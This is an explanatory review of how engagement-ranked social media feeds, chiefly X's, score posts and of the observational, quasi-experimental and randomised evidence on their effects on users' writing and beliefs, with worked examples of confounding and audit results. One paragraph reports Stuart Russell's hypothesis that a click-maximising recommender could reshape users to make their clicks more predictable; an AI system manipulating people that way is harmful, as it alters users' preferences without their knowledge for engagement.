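# How recommender-system feeds affect users' language and beliefs: the observational and quasi-experimental evidence

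## How a feed ranks posts, and what an effect on users would be

A social media feed is the stream of posts a user sees when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X. The simplest kind, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now use a recommender system instead, which is software that predicts how each user will respond to each post, then selects and orders posts accordingly. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether this ordering changes how people write and what they believe.

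### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, is the best-documented case. In the notes to its code release of 15 May 2026, X (2026) describes how its default feed, called For You, comes together. The software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from the rest of the platform, where a search model looks for posts that resemble the user's past interests. Filters take out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of each possible reaction. Likes, replies and reposts are on the list, and so are unwelcome reactions such as muting the author or reporting the post. Each probability is multiplied by a fixed weight, and the products are added:

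score = Σ (weight of the action × probability of the action)

The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights, so they lower a post's score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, reports that the system starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* both list the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photograph's score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175. A jab at a rival football club, with a 3% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.42. The jab ranks higher because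 the user is more likely to reply to it, even though they are over three times as likely to like the photograph. This example leaves out the 2023 formula's separate term for replies that the post's author engages with. The reply weight is the same for hostile and friendly replies.

The weights apply to predictions about how one reader will react, not to reactions that a post has already collected. After the August 2026 release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report was −234 and the weight for a like was 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why this is wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny and would never affect the order without a large weight.

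This method is usually called engagement-based ranking, and platforms other than X use it too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a December 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment. On Bluesky, a smaller network, users instead opt into feeds that independent developers and communities maintain.

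### What X has published, and how the ranking works in 2026

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and thought the weights in the ranking formula were its most important part, since no major platform had published such a formula before. Twitter published the weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code. It withheld the trained models and the data behind them for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company could work out why a given tweet had reached a given user.

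A new system followed in 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release of its code to 20 January and describes a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. The May release added a small trained model that lets outsiders run the whole process. In August X published the actual weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

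The weights had changed by then. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the weights that Business Insider drew from the code as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. These weights give post A a score of 0.075 and post B, the jab, a score of 0.165. Post B still scores higher, but by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.6. If the poster and the reader follow each other, the weight of a reply to an original post rises to 20 and the gap widens again, with post A at 0.15 and post B at 0.615.

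Negative reactions can reverse the result. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, reports a weight of −43.2 in August for the prediction that a reader will mark a post "not interested". A 0.3% chance of that would take 0.13 off post B's score and drop it below the photograph. Whether provocative posts rise under such a formula therefore depends not only on the weights but also on how often the posts draw replies and negative reactions.

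X's ranking weights have kept changing, so a study of Twitter's ranking in 2023 examined a different formula from the current one. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gave the weight of a like as 0.708 and that of "not interested" as −55.72, the fourth change to the latter since August. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies, and that a labelled post is meant to lose the points it would get for those replies. He could not confirm that this rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

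X states in its notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, which is true of how the model estimates relevance. But people still choose the weights, and the code applies more hand-set numbers after the weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists several from August. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. The code can also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. Passive attention counts too, at 0.004 points for each second the model predicts the user will spend on a post. Narayanan had been glad to find no term for passive attention in 2023, because people stare at things they would never choose to share.

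### Three links and five hypotheses

Reading the code, however complete, shows how posts get their places. It cannot show what happens to the reader. A claim that feeds change people joins three links, and most studies test only one of them:

- The ranking changes exposure, meaning the posts a user is actually shown.
- Exposure changes what the user writes.
- Exposure changes what the user believes.

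Milli and colleagues mainly studied how ranking affects exposure. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the first ten tweets picked by the ranking and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They also asked how each tweet made the reader feel about political opponents, but that feeling may not last until the next day. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied how exposure affects what users write, using 235 million Bluesky posts. Its data do not record when anyone viewed a feed, so the study uses a user's first like, repost or other engagement as a proxy for exposure.

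Some experiments vary the ranking and measure beliefs, but observe the steps in between only partly or not at all. This design can capture effects that a ranking has by more than one route. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform when they had the engagement-based feed. Such users see more posts as well as different ones, and a study that varied only the content would miss the effect of the increase. But a ranking can strongly affect which posts people see and have almost no effect on their beliefs, if they disregard most of those posts.

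The best-known prediction about how feeds affect users is that they narrow what users see. Eli Pariser, an American activist, warned in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software which learns from clicks will show people more of what they have already clicked on, until they stop seeing unfamiliar views. If he was right, the range of sources and topics in a user's feed should shrink over time, and perhaps the range of the user's own posts as well.

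The drift-to-extremes hypothesis is that a feed offers slightly more extreme material at each step, because such material holds attention better, and the user's tastes follow. Writers about YouTube called this the "rabbit hole". It predicts that users move from moderate to radical material. Narrowing does not require this movement, since a user could narrow by reading only moderate newspapers.

Pal and colleagues expect users' writing to converge on the language of the feeds they read. They borrow from cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed for television in the 1970s. According to that theory, no single programme matters much, but years of viewing bring people's picture of the world closer to the one television shows. Similarly, a news or science feed might draw very different users towards one shared, more formal manner of writing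 ("mainstreaming"), while a feed built around a community might deepen habits its members already had ("resonance"). Neither change need be extreme, and the rabbit-hole account would not predict that a news feed makes a user's posts more formal.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that a system can maximise clicks both by learning what a user likes and by changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the changed users clicked more and training rewarded whatever led to those clicks. X's published formula scores each post on the reactions it is expected to get, and has no term for how the user might change later. The pressure Russell describes would therefore have to come from something else, such as training on long-run behaviour, or trials in which platforms compare rankings and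 keep the one that brings more people back. His suggestion is also hard to test, because predictions about a user improve as data accumulate, even if the user stays the same.

The alternative to all of these hypotheses is that feeds mostly reflect users' existing tastes. The model learns from what people did, so a person may have an angry feed because they already like angry posts. Milli and colleagues point out that later research found many viewers of extreme YouTube channels arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they already wanted the material. Even a ranking that shows angrier posts than a chronological feed might be showing what the user would have chosen with finer control than a follow button. These hypotheses are compatible, since a feed could both reflect a taste and strengthen it.

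### Measuring language and belief

To tell these apart, a study must measure both language and belief. The oldest commonly used tool for measuring language is the word-category count. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program with dictionaries for categories such as anger, certainty or first-person pronouns, and it reports the share of a text's words in each category. Pal and colleagues used the 2022 version. LIWC is transparent and fast, but it ignores context, so it scores "not happy at all" as positive emotion.

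Toxicity scores come from a classifier trained on human ratings to estimate how likely readers are to find a text rude or hostile. These classifiers use some context, but they also reproduce the raters' biases. They have tended to rate African American English as ruder than it is, which matters a lot if the feed serves Black users.

A sentence embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can then measure whether a user's posts become more similar to the posts in a feed. But this similarity reflects both subject and style. Someone who starts posting about vaccines will move closer to a science feed even if their writing style stays the same, and a furious critic's posts about vaccines may be close to posts defending them.

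Researchers mostly measure beliefs with surveys. One common method is to ask about policy, such as whether taxes should rise or which problems the government should tackle first. Answers about priorities can shift because an issue is in the news, even if nobody's convictions have changed. The other common method is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 degrees, which researchers use as a measure of affective polarization. The gap can widen because people have cooled towards their opponents or because they have warmed to their own side, which raises a different concern.

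These scales use different units, so studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people differ from one another on a scale. If thermometer ratings have an SD of 20 degrees, a 2-degree shift is 0.1 SD.

### What makes an effect causal

Suppose a user's posts grow angrier over a year with a ranked feed. The feed caused the change only to the extent that the same person, in the same year, would have written less angrily without it. Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each user *i*, *Y*ᵢ(1) with the feed and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it. The causal effect for that user is the difference *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so no study can observe the effect for a single person, and researchers instead estimate an average over many people.

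The effect of a ranked feed has to be defined relative to a specific alternative, because comparing it with a chronological feed, a differently ranked feed, or no social media at all may give different results. The notation assumes that one user's outcomes do not depend on which feed other users have. This is doubtful on a social network, where one person's angry post becomes part of another person's feed.

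The missing outcome is mostly not a problem when measuring how ranking changes what people see. Milli and colleagues collected both lists of tweets for the same person at nearly the same moment, so they could compare what the ranking showed with what a chronological feed would have shown. Nobody can observe what the same person would write over the same year, or come to believe, under each feed.

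An observational study records what people saw, wrote or believed and looks for patterns, without assigning anyone to a feed. It can follow millions of people for years, but the people with one kind of feed may have differed from the rest to begin with. A quasi-experimental study doesn't assign people to feeds either, but it constructs or finds a credible comparison group. Pal and colleagues compared users who took up a feed with matched users who had posted and written in similar ways beforehand but never engaged with it. Other quasi-experiments use an event outside the users' control, such as an outage or a sudden change in the ranking.

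In a randomised study, researchers assign feeds by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran one on X in 2023. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), they assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and surveyed them before and after on topics including their policy priorities. Pal and colleagues consider such trials ideal but often impractical on social media, where people choose their own feeds. The trials also tend to be short, and seven weeks may not be enough for the slow, cumulative change that cultivation theory describes. To study that change, researchers still depend on the longer records that only observational and quasi-experimental work provides.

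## Why it is hard to tell the feed's effect from the user's own choices

In studies without random assignment, existing differences between users can produce an apparent effect where there is none, or hide a real one.

### Selection into feeds

Take 1,000 users of a platform that offers an optional news feed. Of these, 300 follow the news closely, and 3.0% of the words they post are angry. The other 700 care less about news, and 1.5% of their words are angry. In the first group, 60% of users join the feed, compared with 10% in the second. Suppose that joining raises a user's angry-word rate by 0.1 percentage points.

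| | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| News-minded | 180 users, 3.1% | 120 users, 3.0% |
| Others | 70 users, 1.6% | 630 users, 1.5% |
| All | 250 users, 2.68% | 750 users, 1.74% |

A researcher who compares all joiners with all non-joiners finds a gap of 0.94 points, more than nine times the true effect of 0.1. The other 0.84 points existed before anyone joined, because news-minded people make up 72% of the joiners and only 16% of the non-joiners. Comparing joiners with non-joiners within each row gives the true effect.

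That comparison is easy here because the table labels the news-minded users. Researchers studying real users have to infer their interests from what they post, and any differences in interests they miss get counted as part of the feed's estimated effect. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, calls this the selection problem. He shows that data on who received a treatment and how they fared are always compatible with the treatment making no difference. However large the dataset, ruling out that possibility requires an assumption about how people came to be treated, and the credibility of that assumption depends on the case.

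### The ranking learns from the user

Where a platform has one default feed, nobody opts in, but users still shape what they see. Suppose a woman loses her job in March, grows angrier and starts liking angry posts. In April the ranking shows her more of them, and in May her own posts are angrier. A researcher who found that April's feed predicted May's posts might credit the feed with a change that began with the job loss. The feed may also have prolonged her anger, in which case its effect is smaller than it looks but not zero.

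It is a mistake to treat every click as evidence of a user's tastes, because the ranking decided what the user could click on. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls this problem algorithmic confounding. Platforms make it worse when they retrain their models on behaviour that earlier recommendations helped produce.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed this loop in a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to these clips' ranking scores for users in the treatment group, stopping once a user had received one of the clips. This changed at most one of the roughly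 400 videos the average user gets each day.

The clips had the opposite of their intended effect. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users in the treatment group with 100,000 controls. That week, total use was 2.18% higher in the treatment group, and use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher. After the boost ended, total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

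They suggest that the ranking had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it, and that the model learned from users' reactions to the clips. Changes in the treatment group's feeds well beyond the clips support this explanation. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most were generally those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

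Luo and colleagues inferred the model's updates from these changes in the feeds, and they cannot fully rule out that the clips simply made people like the app more. But viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, did not change, which counts against this explanation. Their theory also predicts the largest shifts among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment does establish that a tiny change can alter behaviour for weeks. A researcher who studied these users in June without the assignment records would see that their feeds and habits differed, but could not tell which had changed first.

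### Friends who were alike to begin with

Many of the posts in a feed come from accounts the user follows, and people tend to connect with people like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might have jumped because Joey inspired him. Or they might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind that interest might have led each of them to jump.

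Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot separate a friend's influence from the effect of a shared trait when that trait is hidden, unless researchers add strong assumptions. For example, if Joey posted angrily last month, he probably has a short temper. If short-tempered people befriend each other, his friend Ian probably has one too, and Ian's temper affects what he will write next month. Joey's past posts therefore predict Ian's future posts even if Ian never reads them. Controlling for Ian's own past posts does not remove this correlation, because they are an imperfect guide to his temper. To remove it, researchers would have to measure the part of the trait that affects posting, or the part that affects friendship.

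Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a way around this problem in a 2007 study of whether obesity spreads between friends. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared cause should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tried this test on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anyone else. Instead, a hidden trait drove people's behaviour, and people tended to befriend others with a similar trait. About 77% of the networks still showed an asymmetry in the direction that real influence would produce.

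Homophily can also make influence look like personal taste. In another of their simulations, each person starts with a choice made by coin flip, and then people repeatedly copy a random friend. Friends tend to share a trait that doesn't affect the choice, but over time the trait comes to predict it. In the same way, a phrase that users picked up from one another could look like a natural expression of their politics.

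Shalizi and Thomas suggest partial remedies, such as calculating how large an association homophily alone could produce, or using the communities within a network as a stand-in for the hidden trait. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (2016) develops the second approach by inferring people's hidden positions from the pattern of their ties. This works only to the extent that the ties reveal the traits that matter.

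### The reflection problem

In studies that compare a user with the average of a group, it is also hard to tell whether the group influences the user, the user influences the group, or something else influences both, even if no traits are hidden. Manski compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing any optics.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, works this out with a linear model. For angry words, and leaving out chance variation, it would be:

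angry words = β × (group's average angry words) + γ × (own interest in politics)

Suppose the percentage of angry words a person writes equals β times the group's average percentage plus γ times the person's own interest. Here β measures the group's influence and γ the effect of the person's interest. If everyone in a group has an interest of 2 and writes 2% angry words, then β = 0 and γ = 1 fit the data, since 0 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 2. So do β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. More data from the same group would fit both pairs of values equally well. But if a new ranking hid the group's angry posts from its members, their rate would stay at 2% if β = 0 and fall to 1% if β = 0.5.

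Researchers can separate the two effects if members of a group differ in their interest and groups differ in their average interest. They also need to know who belongs to each person's group. Manski shows that they cannot infer group membership from behaviour alone. This seriously limits feed research, because outsiders rarely have records of whose posts a user saw. Timestamps help, since nobody can respond to a post that does not exist yet, but they do not remove the problem of hidden similarity, because Shalizi and Thomas's proof already accounts for the order of events.

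### Shared events, spillovers and bundled changes

People who are connected also tend to live through the same events, a problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding. In one example, Ian and Joey both jump off the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 because it is collapsing. On social media, an election can fill a news feed with angry posts and also anger the feed's readers directly, so that they would have been angry even without reading it. Following the same users over time does not solve this problem if the election affects the kind of people who use news feeds more than it affects others.

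Spillovers are effects on users outside the treated group. Suppose joining a feed adds 0.1 points to a user's angry-word rate, and reading the joiners' posts adds 0.04 points to everyone else's. Comparing joiners with otherwise identical non-joiners gives an effect of 0.06 points, even though the feed has raised the rate in both groups.

Spillovers can also occur through the software. When a platform tests two rankings, both often train on the reactions of all users. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a test in which users of the new ranking engage more with recent posts. The old ranking then trains on their reactions, so the control group's feed also changes. Brennan (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, confirmed this bias in a large live test on a global recommender system. Training each ranking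 only on its own users' reactions reduces the bias but leaves each with less data to learn from. Luo and colleagues expect any such spillover to have made the estimates in their sleep-reminder experiment too small. They expect the spillover to be limited because only 10% of the platform's users were in the treatment group.

A treatment often combines several changes. Facebook's 2018 ranking update promoted posts from friends and demoted posts from publishers, so a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect. The first like or repost, which Pal and colleagues treat as the start of exposure, may also mark the start of a more active period on Bluesky generally. Randomisation does not solve this problem. The celebrity clips combined a famous face with a plea to go to bed, so the experiment measured only their combined effect.

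### Four substitutes for random assignment

Quasi-experimental methods differ in what they put in place of the missing outcome. Matching uses similar people who did not join:

effect = Σ (share of joiners who are of type *k*) × (joiners' average − non-joiners' average, within type *k*)

In the example, this is 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.1. Researchers can't sort users into types by hand when there are hundreds of characteristics, so they estimate each user's propensity score, the probability of joining given those characteristics, and compare users with similar scores.

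*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) sets out two conditions for estimating the effect of joining by comparing joiners with similar non-joiners. The first, unconfoundedness, means that joining is as good as random among users with the same measured characteristics. The second, overlap, means that every group of such users includes both joiners and non-joiners. Researchers can check overlap directly, but they can only test unconfoundedness indirectly, for instance with a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" on an outcome measured before anyone joined. If someone had matched the 1,000 users on a trait unrelated to interest in news, a placebo test on the month before joining would show an "effect" of 0.84 points.

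Difference-in-differences uses the change among non-joiners as an estimate of how joiners would have changed anyway:

effect = (joiners after − joiners before) − (non-joiners after − non-joiners before)

Subtracting the non-joiners' change from the joiners' change cancels out lasting differences between the groups. In a quiet month, this gives the feed's true effect of 0.1 points, even if nobody knows which users are news-minded. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the feed both groups would have changed by the same amount. Suppose 72% of joiners and 16% of non-joiners are news-minded, and an election raises the rate among news-minded users by 0.2 points. The joiners' average rises by 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.244 points, and the non-joiners' by 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. The estimate is then 0.21, about twice the true effect. Comparing only news-minded users gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1,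 which is why many studies combine this method with matching.

The usual check on parallel trends, whether the groups moved together in earlier months, would not help here because both rates were flat until the election. Data from a previous election would be more useful, since they would show news-minded users reacting more strongly.

A change that reaches every user at once leaves no comparison group. An interrupted time series then uses the group's own past:

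effect = level after the change − level that the earlier trend predicts

This method assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. If all 250 joiners had joined in election week, their rate would have jumped from 2.58% to 2.82%, and researchers using the method would attribute the whole 0.24-point rise to the feed. They can check the assumptions by repeating the calculation for people the change did not reach, or for dates when nothing changed. Here the non-joiners' 0.03-point rise would give them reason to suspect that something else had happened, but it would greatly understate the election's effect on the joiners.

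An instrumental variable is something that shifts exposure without affecting the outcome in any other way. In its simplest form, with two groups that differ only in the instrument:

effect = (difference in the outcome) ÷ (difference in exposure)

The sleep-reminder experiment is a clean example because eligibility for the boost was random. A clip reached 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, a difference of 0.1622. Daily use was 0.0202 SD higher in the treatment group. This intention-to-treat effect is small partly because most of the group never received a clip. Dividing 0.0202 by 0.1622 gives an estimated effect of about 0.12 SD on users who received a clip because of the boost, though the effect on other users may differ.

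The calculation assumes that assignment affected use only through the clips. If assignment also affected use in some other way, dividing by 0.1622 would multiply that effect by about six. Luo and colleagues checked this with users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., whom the boost could not reach. In that group, assignment changed daily use by only 0.0013 SD, less than the standard error of 0.0014. Researchers who use rainfall or an outage instead of a lottery must also argue that the users it affected were not already different from other users.

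### How adjustment compares with a randomised benchmark

A check can expose a bad estimate, but an estimate that passes may still be wrong. A stronger test is to see whether an observational method can reproduce an effect already known from a randomised experiment. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job-training programme. In the experiment, the programme raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. When LaLonde replaced the randomised controls with people from national surveys, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

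Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with modern methods. Once they had ensured that the treated and untreated groups included people with similar characteristics, the methods largely agreed, but the estimates generally still failed placebo tests, which look for effects where none should exist. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is correct, because the methods can share the same hidden bias.

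Eckles and Bakshy (2017) ran the same kind of test on Facebook in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*. For a small random fraction of user-link pairs, Facebook withheld the News Feed stories telling the user that a friend had shared the link. Users who saw such a story went on to share the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users whose stories were withheld, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

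Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised controls with 677 million observations of users who, for ordinary reasons, had not seen a friend share the link. They used propensity scores to adjust for different sets of characteristics.

| Adjustment | Estimated ratio | Excess over the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | about 22 | 231% |
| Age, gender, and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
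| Age, gender, and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables, including past sharing from every website | 7.4 | under 10% |

Adjusting for demographics, which many studies rely on, removed little of the bias. Adding a count of how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months removed about 91% of it, and the full set of variables removed 97%. The estimate using the full set was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. For studies of language, the closest equivalent of the sharing count is a user's own earlier writing.

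However, all the observational estimates remained badly biased for websites that few people had shared before, because there was little past behaviour to adjust for. A study of whether feeds spread new slang or support for a new political cause would have the same problem.

The size of the error also depends on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. As a ratio, the unadjusted estimate was 28.5 against a true 6.8, but in percentage points it was 0.126 against 0.111. The percentage-point figures were close because people rarely shared a link without seeing a friend share it, so there was little other sharing to mistake for an effect. People write angry words with or without a feed, however, and in the example of 1,000 users the unadjusted gap is more than nine times the true effect even in percentage points.

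Adjustment did much worse in a later test, also on Facebook. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to recover the results of 663 randomised advertising experiments by comparing users who saw an ad with users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics per user. For outcomes early in the buying process, such as page views, the median true increase was 29%. Propensity-score matching gave 173%. Double machine learning, a newer method that models both who sees the ad and who would have responded anyway, gave 83%. For outcomes at the end of the process, such as purchases, the median true increase was 5%, and the two methods gave 64% and 24% respectively.

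Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show an ad, and the outcome depends partly on the predicted chance that the user will respond. Facebook does not usually keep each auction's details, so nobody can later reconstruct why one user saw an ad and another did not. Since feeds also rank posts by predicted response, studies of recommended posts may be closer to the ad case than to Eckles and Bakshy's, in which a friend first had to share the link.

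Platforms could make it easier to separate the feed's effect from the user's own choices by keeping better records. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that they log an item a user saw alongside another that could have appeared in its place, and the relative probability of the two. When chance decides between them, the log records a small experiment, so researchers can estimate effects even if hidden traits influenced which two items were candidates. Many platforms could build such logs from the candidate lists they already produce. The logs would be better suited to measuring the effect of a single post than that of a year's reading, because each entry compares only two items.

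## Audits of what the ranking shows people

An audit of a recommender system tests whether ranking changes what people see. It records which posts the system shows and compares them with a baseline, often a chronological feed. Researchers get these records in four main ways. They use a group of users whom the platform has kept off the ranking, capture a ranked and a chronological feed for one person at the same moment, ask volunteers to share what they see over days or weeks, or run automated accounts that pose as users.

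### Twitter's held-out group

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used the company's internal data to compare this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. For any set of tweets, they calculated:

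amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw one ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw one) − 1

At 0%, users of both feeds are equally likely to see a tweet from the set, and at 100%, users of the ranked feed are twice as likely to see one.

The team followed 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that the ranking favours extreme parties.

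Among individual politicians, however, amplification had no clear relation to party. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once, even if that user sees several of its politicians. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 users in chronological feeds and 150 in ranked feeds, an amplification of 50%. If party A's politicians have no users in common in either feed, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300, also 50%. If party B's politicians have no users in common in chronological feeds but 100 in common in ranked feeds, the party still reaches 200 users, so its amplification is 0%.

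Results for news depended on who rated the outlets. By the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies media bias, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing partisan outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. By the ratings of a competitor, Ad Fontes Media, amplification of left-wing partisan outlets was relatively low, at 10.5%.

Random assignment makes this design strong, but only a platform can create the held-out group. Users in that group still read posts that people with ranked feeds had shared, and Huszár and colleagues expect that this spillover made their estimates too small. Twitter also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing during the experiment.

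### One reader, two feeds

Outside researchers can instead collect both the ranked and chronological feeds for the same person, as Milli and colleagues did. Their browser extension copied the ranked tweets while an overlay hid the page, and they fetched the chronological tweets through Twitter's data interface. Participants then answered questions about each of the roughly 20 tweets, in random order.

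The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The reader's opponents wrote a larger share of the political tweets in the ranked feed (16%) than in the chronological one (11%).

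Participants' own reactions changed less than the tone of the tweets. The ranked tweets made them 0.27 SD angrier but also 0.12 SD happier. They felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents and 0.08 SD better about their own side. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (by 0.18 SD). This is evidence that the ranking doesn't simply give people the political tweets they would choose if they had finer control over their feeds.

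Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform could choose from far more than the study's 20 tweets, so it might be able to avoid this.

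Comparing ranked and chronological feeds captured at the same time misses the ranking's slower effects. A ranked feed introduces people to accounts they may later follow, and it rewards some kinds of writing over others. Both processes change what later appears in the chronological feed. The full effect of ranking could therefore be larger than the difference between the two feeds.

### Three weeks of shared feeds

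Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, recorded what 243 American volunteers saw on X over three weeks in late 2023. A browser extension logged every tweet they loaded, including those on profiles and other pages. Tweets outside the main feeds made up two-thirds of what participants saw in the first week, and audits of those feeds miss them. The extension did not log anything participants read in the phone app.

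Wang and colleagues let participants browse as usual for one week. To separate the effect of the ranking from people's choice of feed, they then randomly assigned each participant to a locked feed, either ranked or chronological, for the second week and switched them to the other for the third.

News links appeared in 0.94% of the tweets participants saw in the ranked feed, compared with 3.26% in the chronological feed. Participants loaded about 700 more tweets in the ranked week but saw 30 fewer with news links.

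The news that remained came from less extreme outlets. Ad Fontes rates outlets from −42 on the left to +42 on the right, and Wang and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from zero. The New York Times is about 8 points from zero, and the right-wing site Newsmax about 21. Outlets in the chronological week were on average 1.2 points more extreme, and they also matched participants' own politics more closely. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite of both results. Although the paper's title includes the phrase "higher quality", the difference in the outlets' reliability was not statistically significant.

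### Why audits of one platform disagree

Milli and colleagues found that ranking made Twitter more partisan in February 2023, while Wang and colleagues found that it made the news there less extreme at the end of the same year. The ranking had changed in between, but the studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked readers to judge each tweet. Wang and colleagues scored the outlets behind news links, which appeared in fewer than 2% of the tweets in their data. An angry tweet with no link would make a feed more hostile in the readers' judgement but leave its news score unchanged, and the same tweet with a link to a moderate newspaper would make the news score more moderate.

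Audit results also depend on the choice of baseline. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other German party. Politicians from the centre-left SPD, which led the government, appeared in it 12 times less often than they posted. In 2020, Huszár and colleagues found that the AfD gained less from ranking than Germany's moderate parties did.

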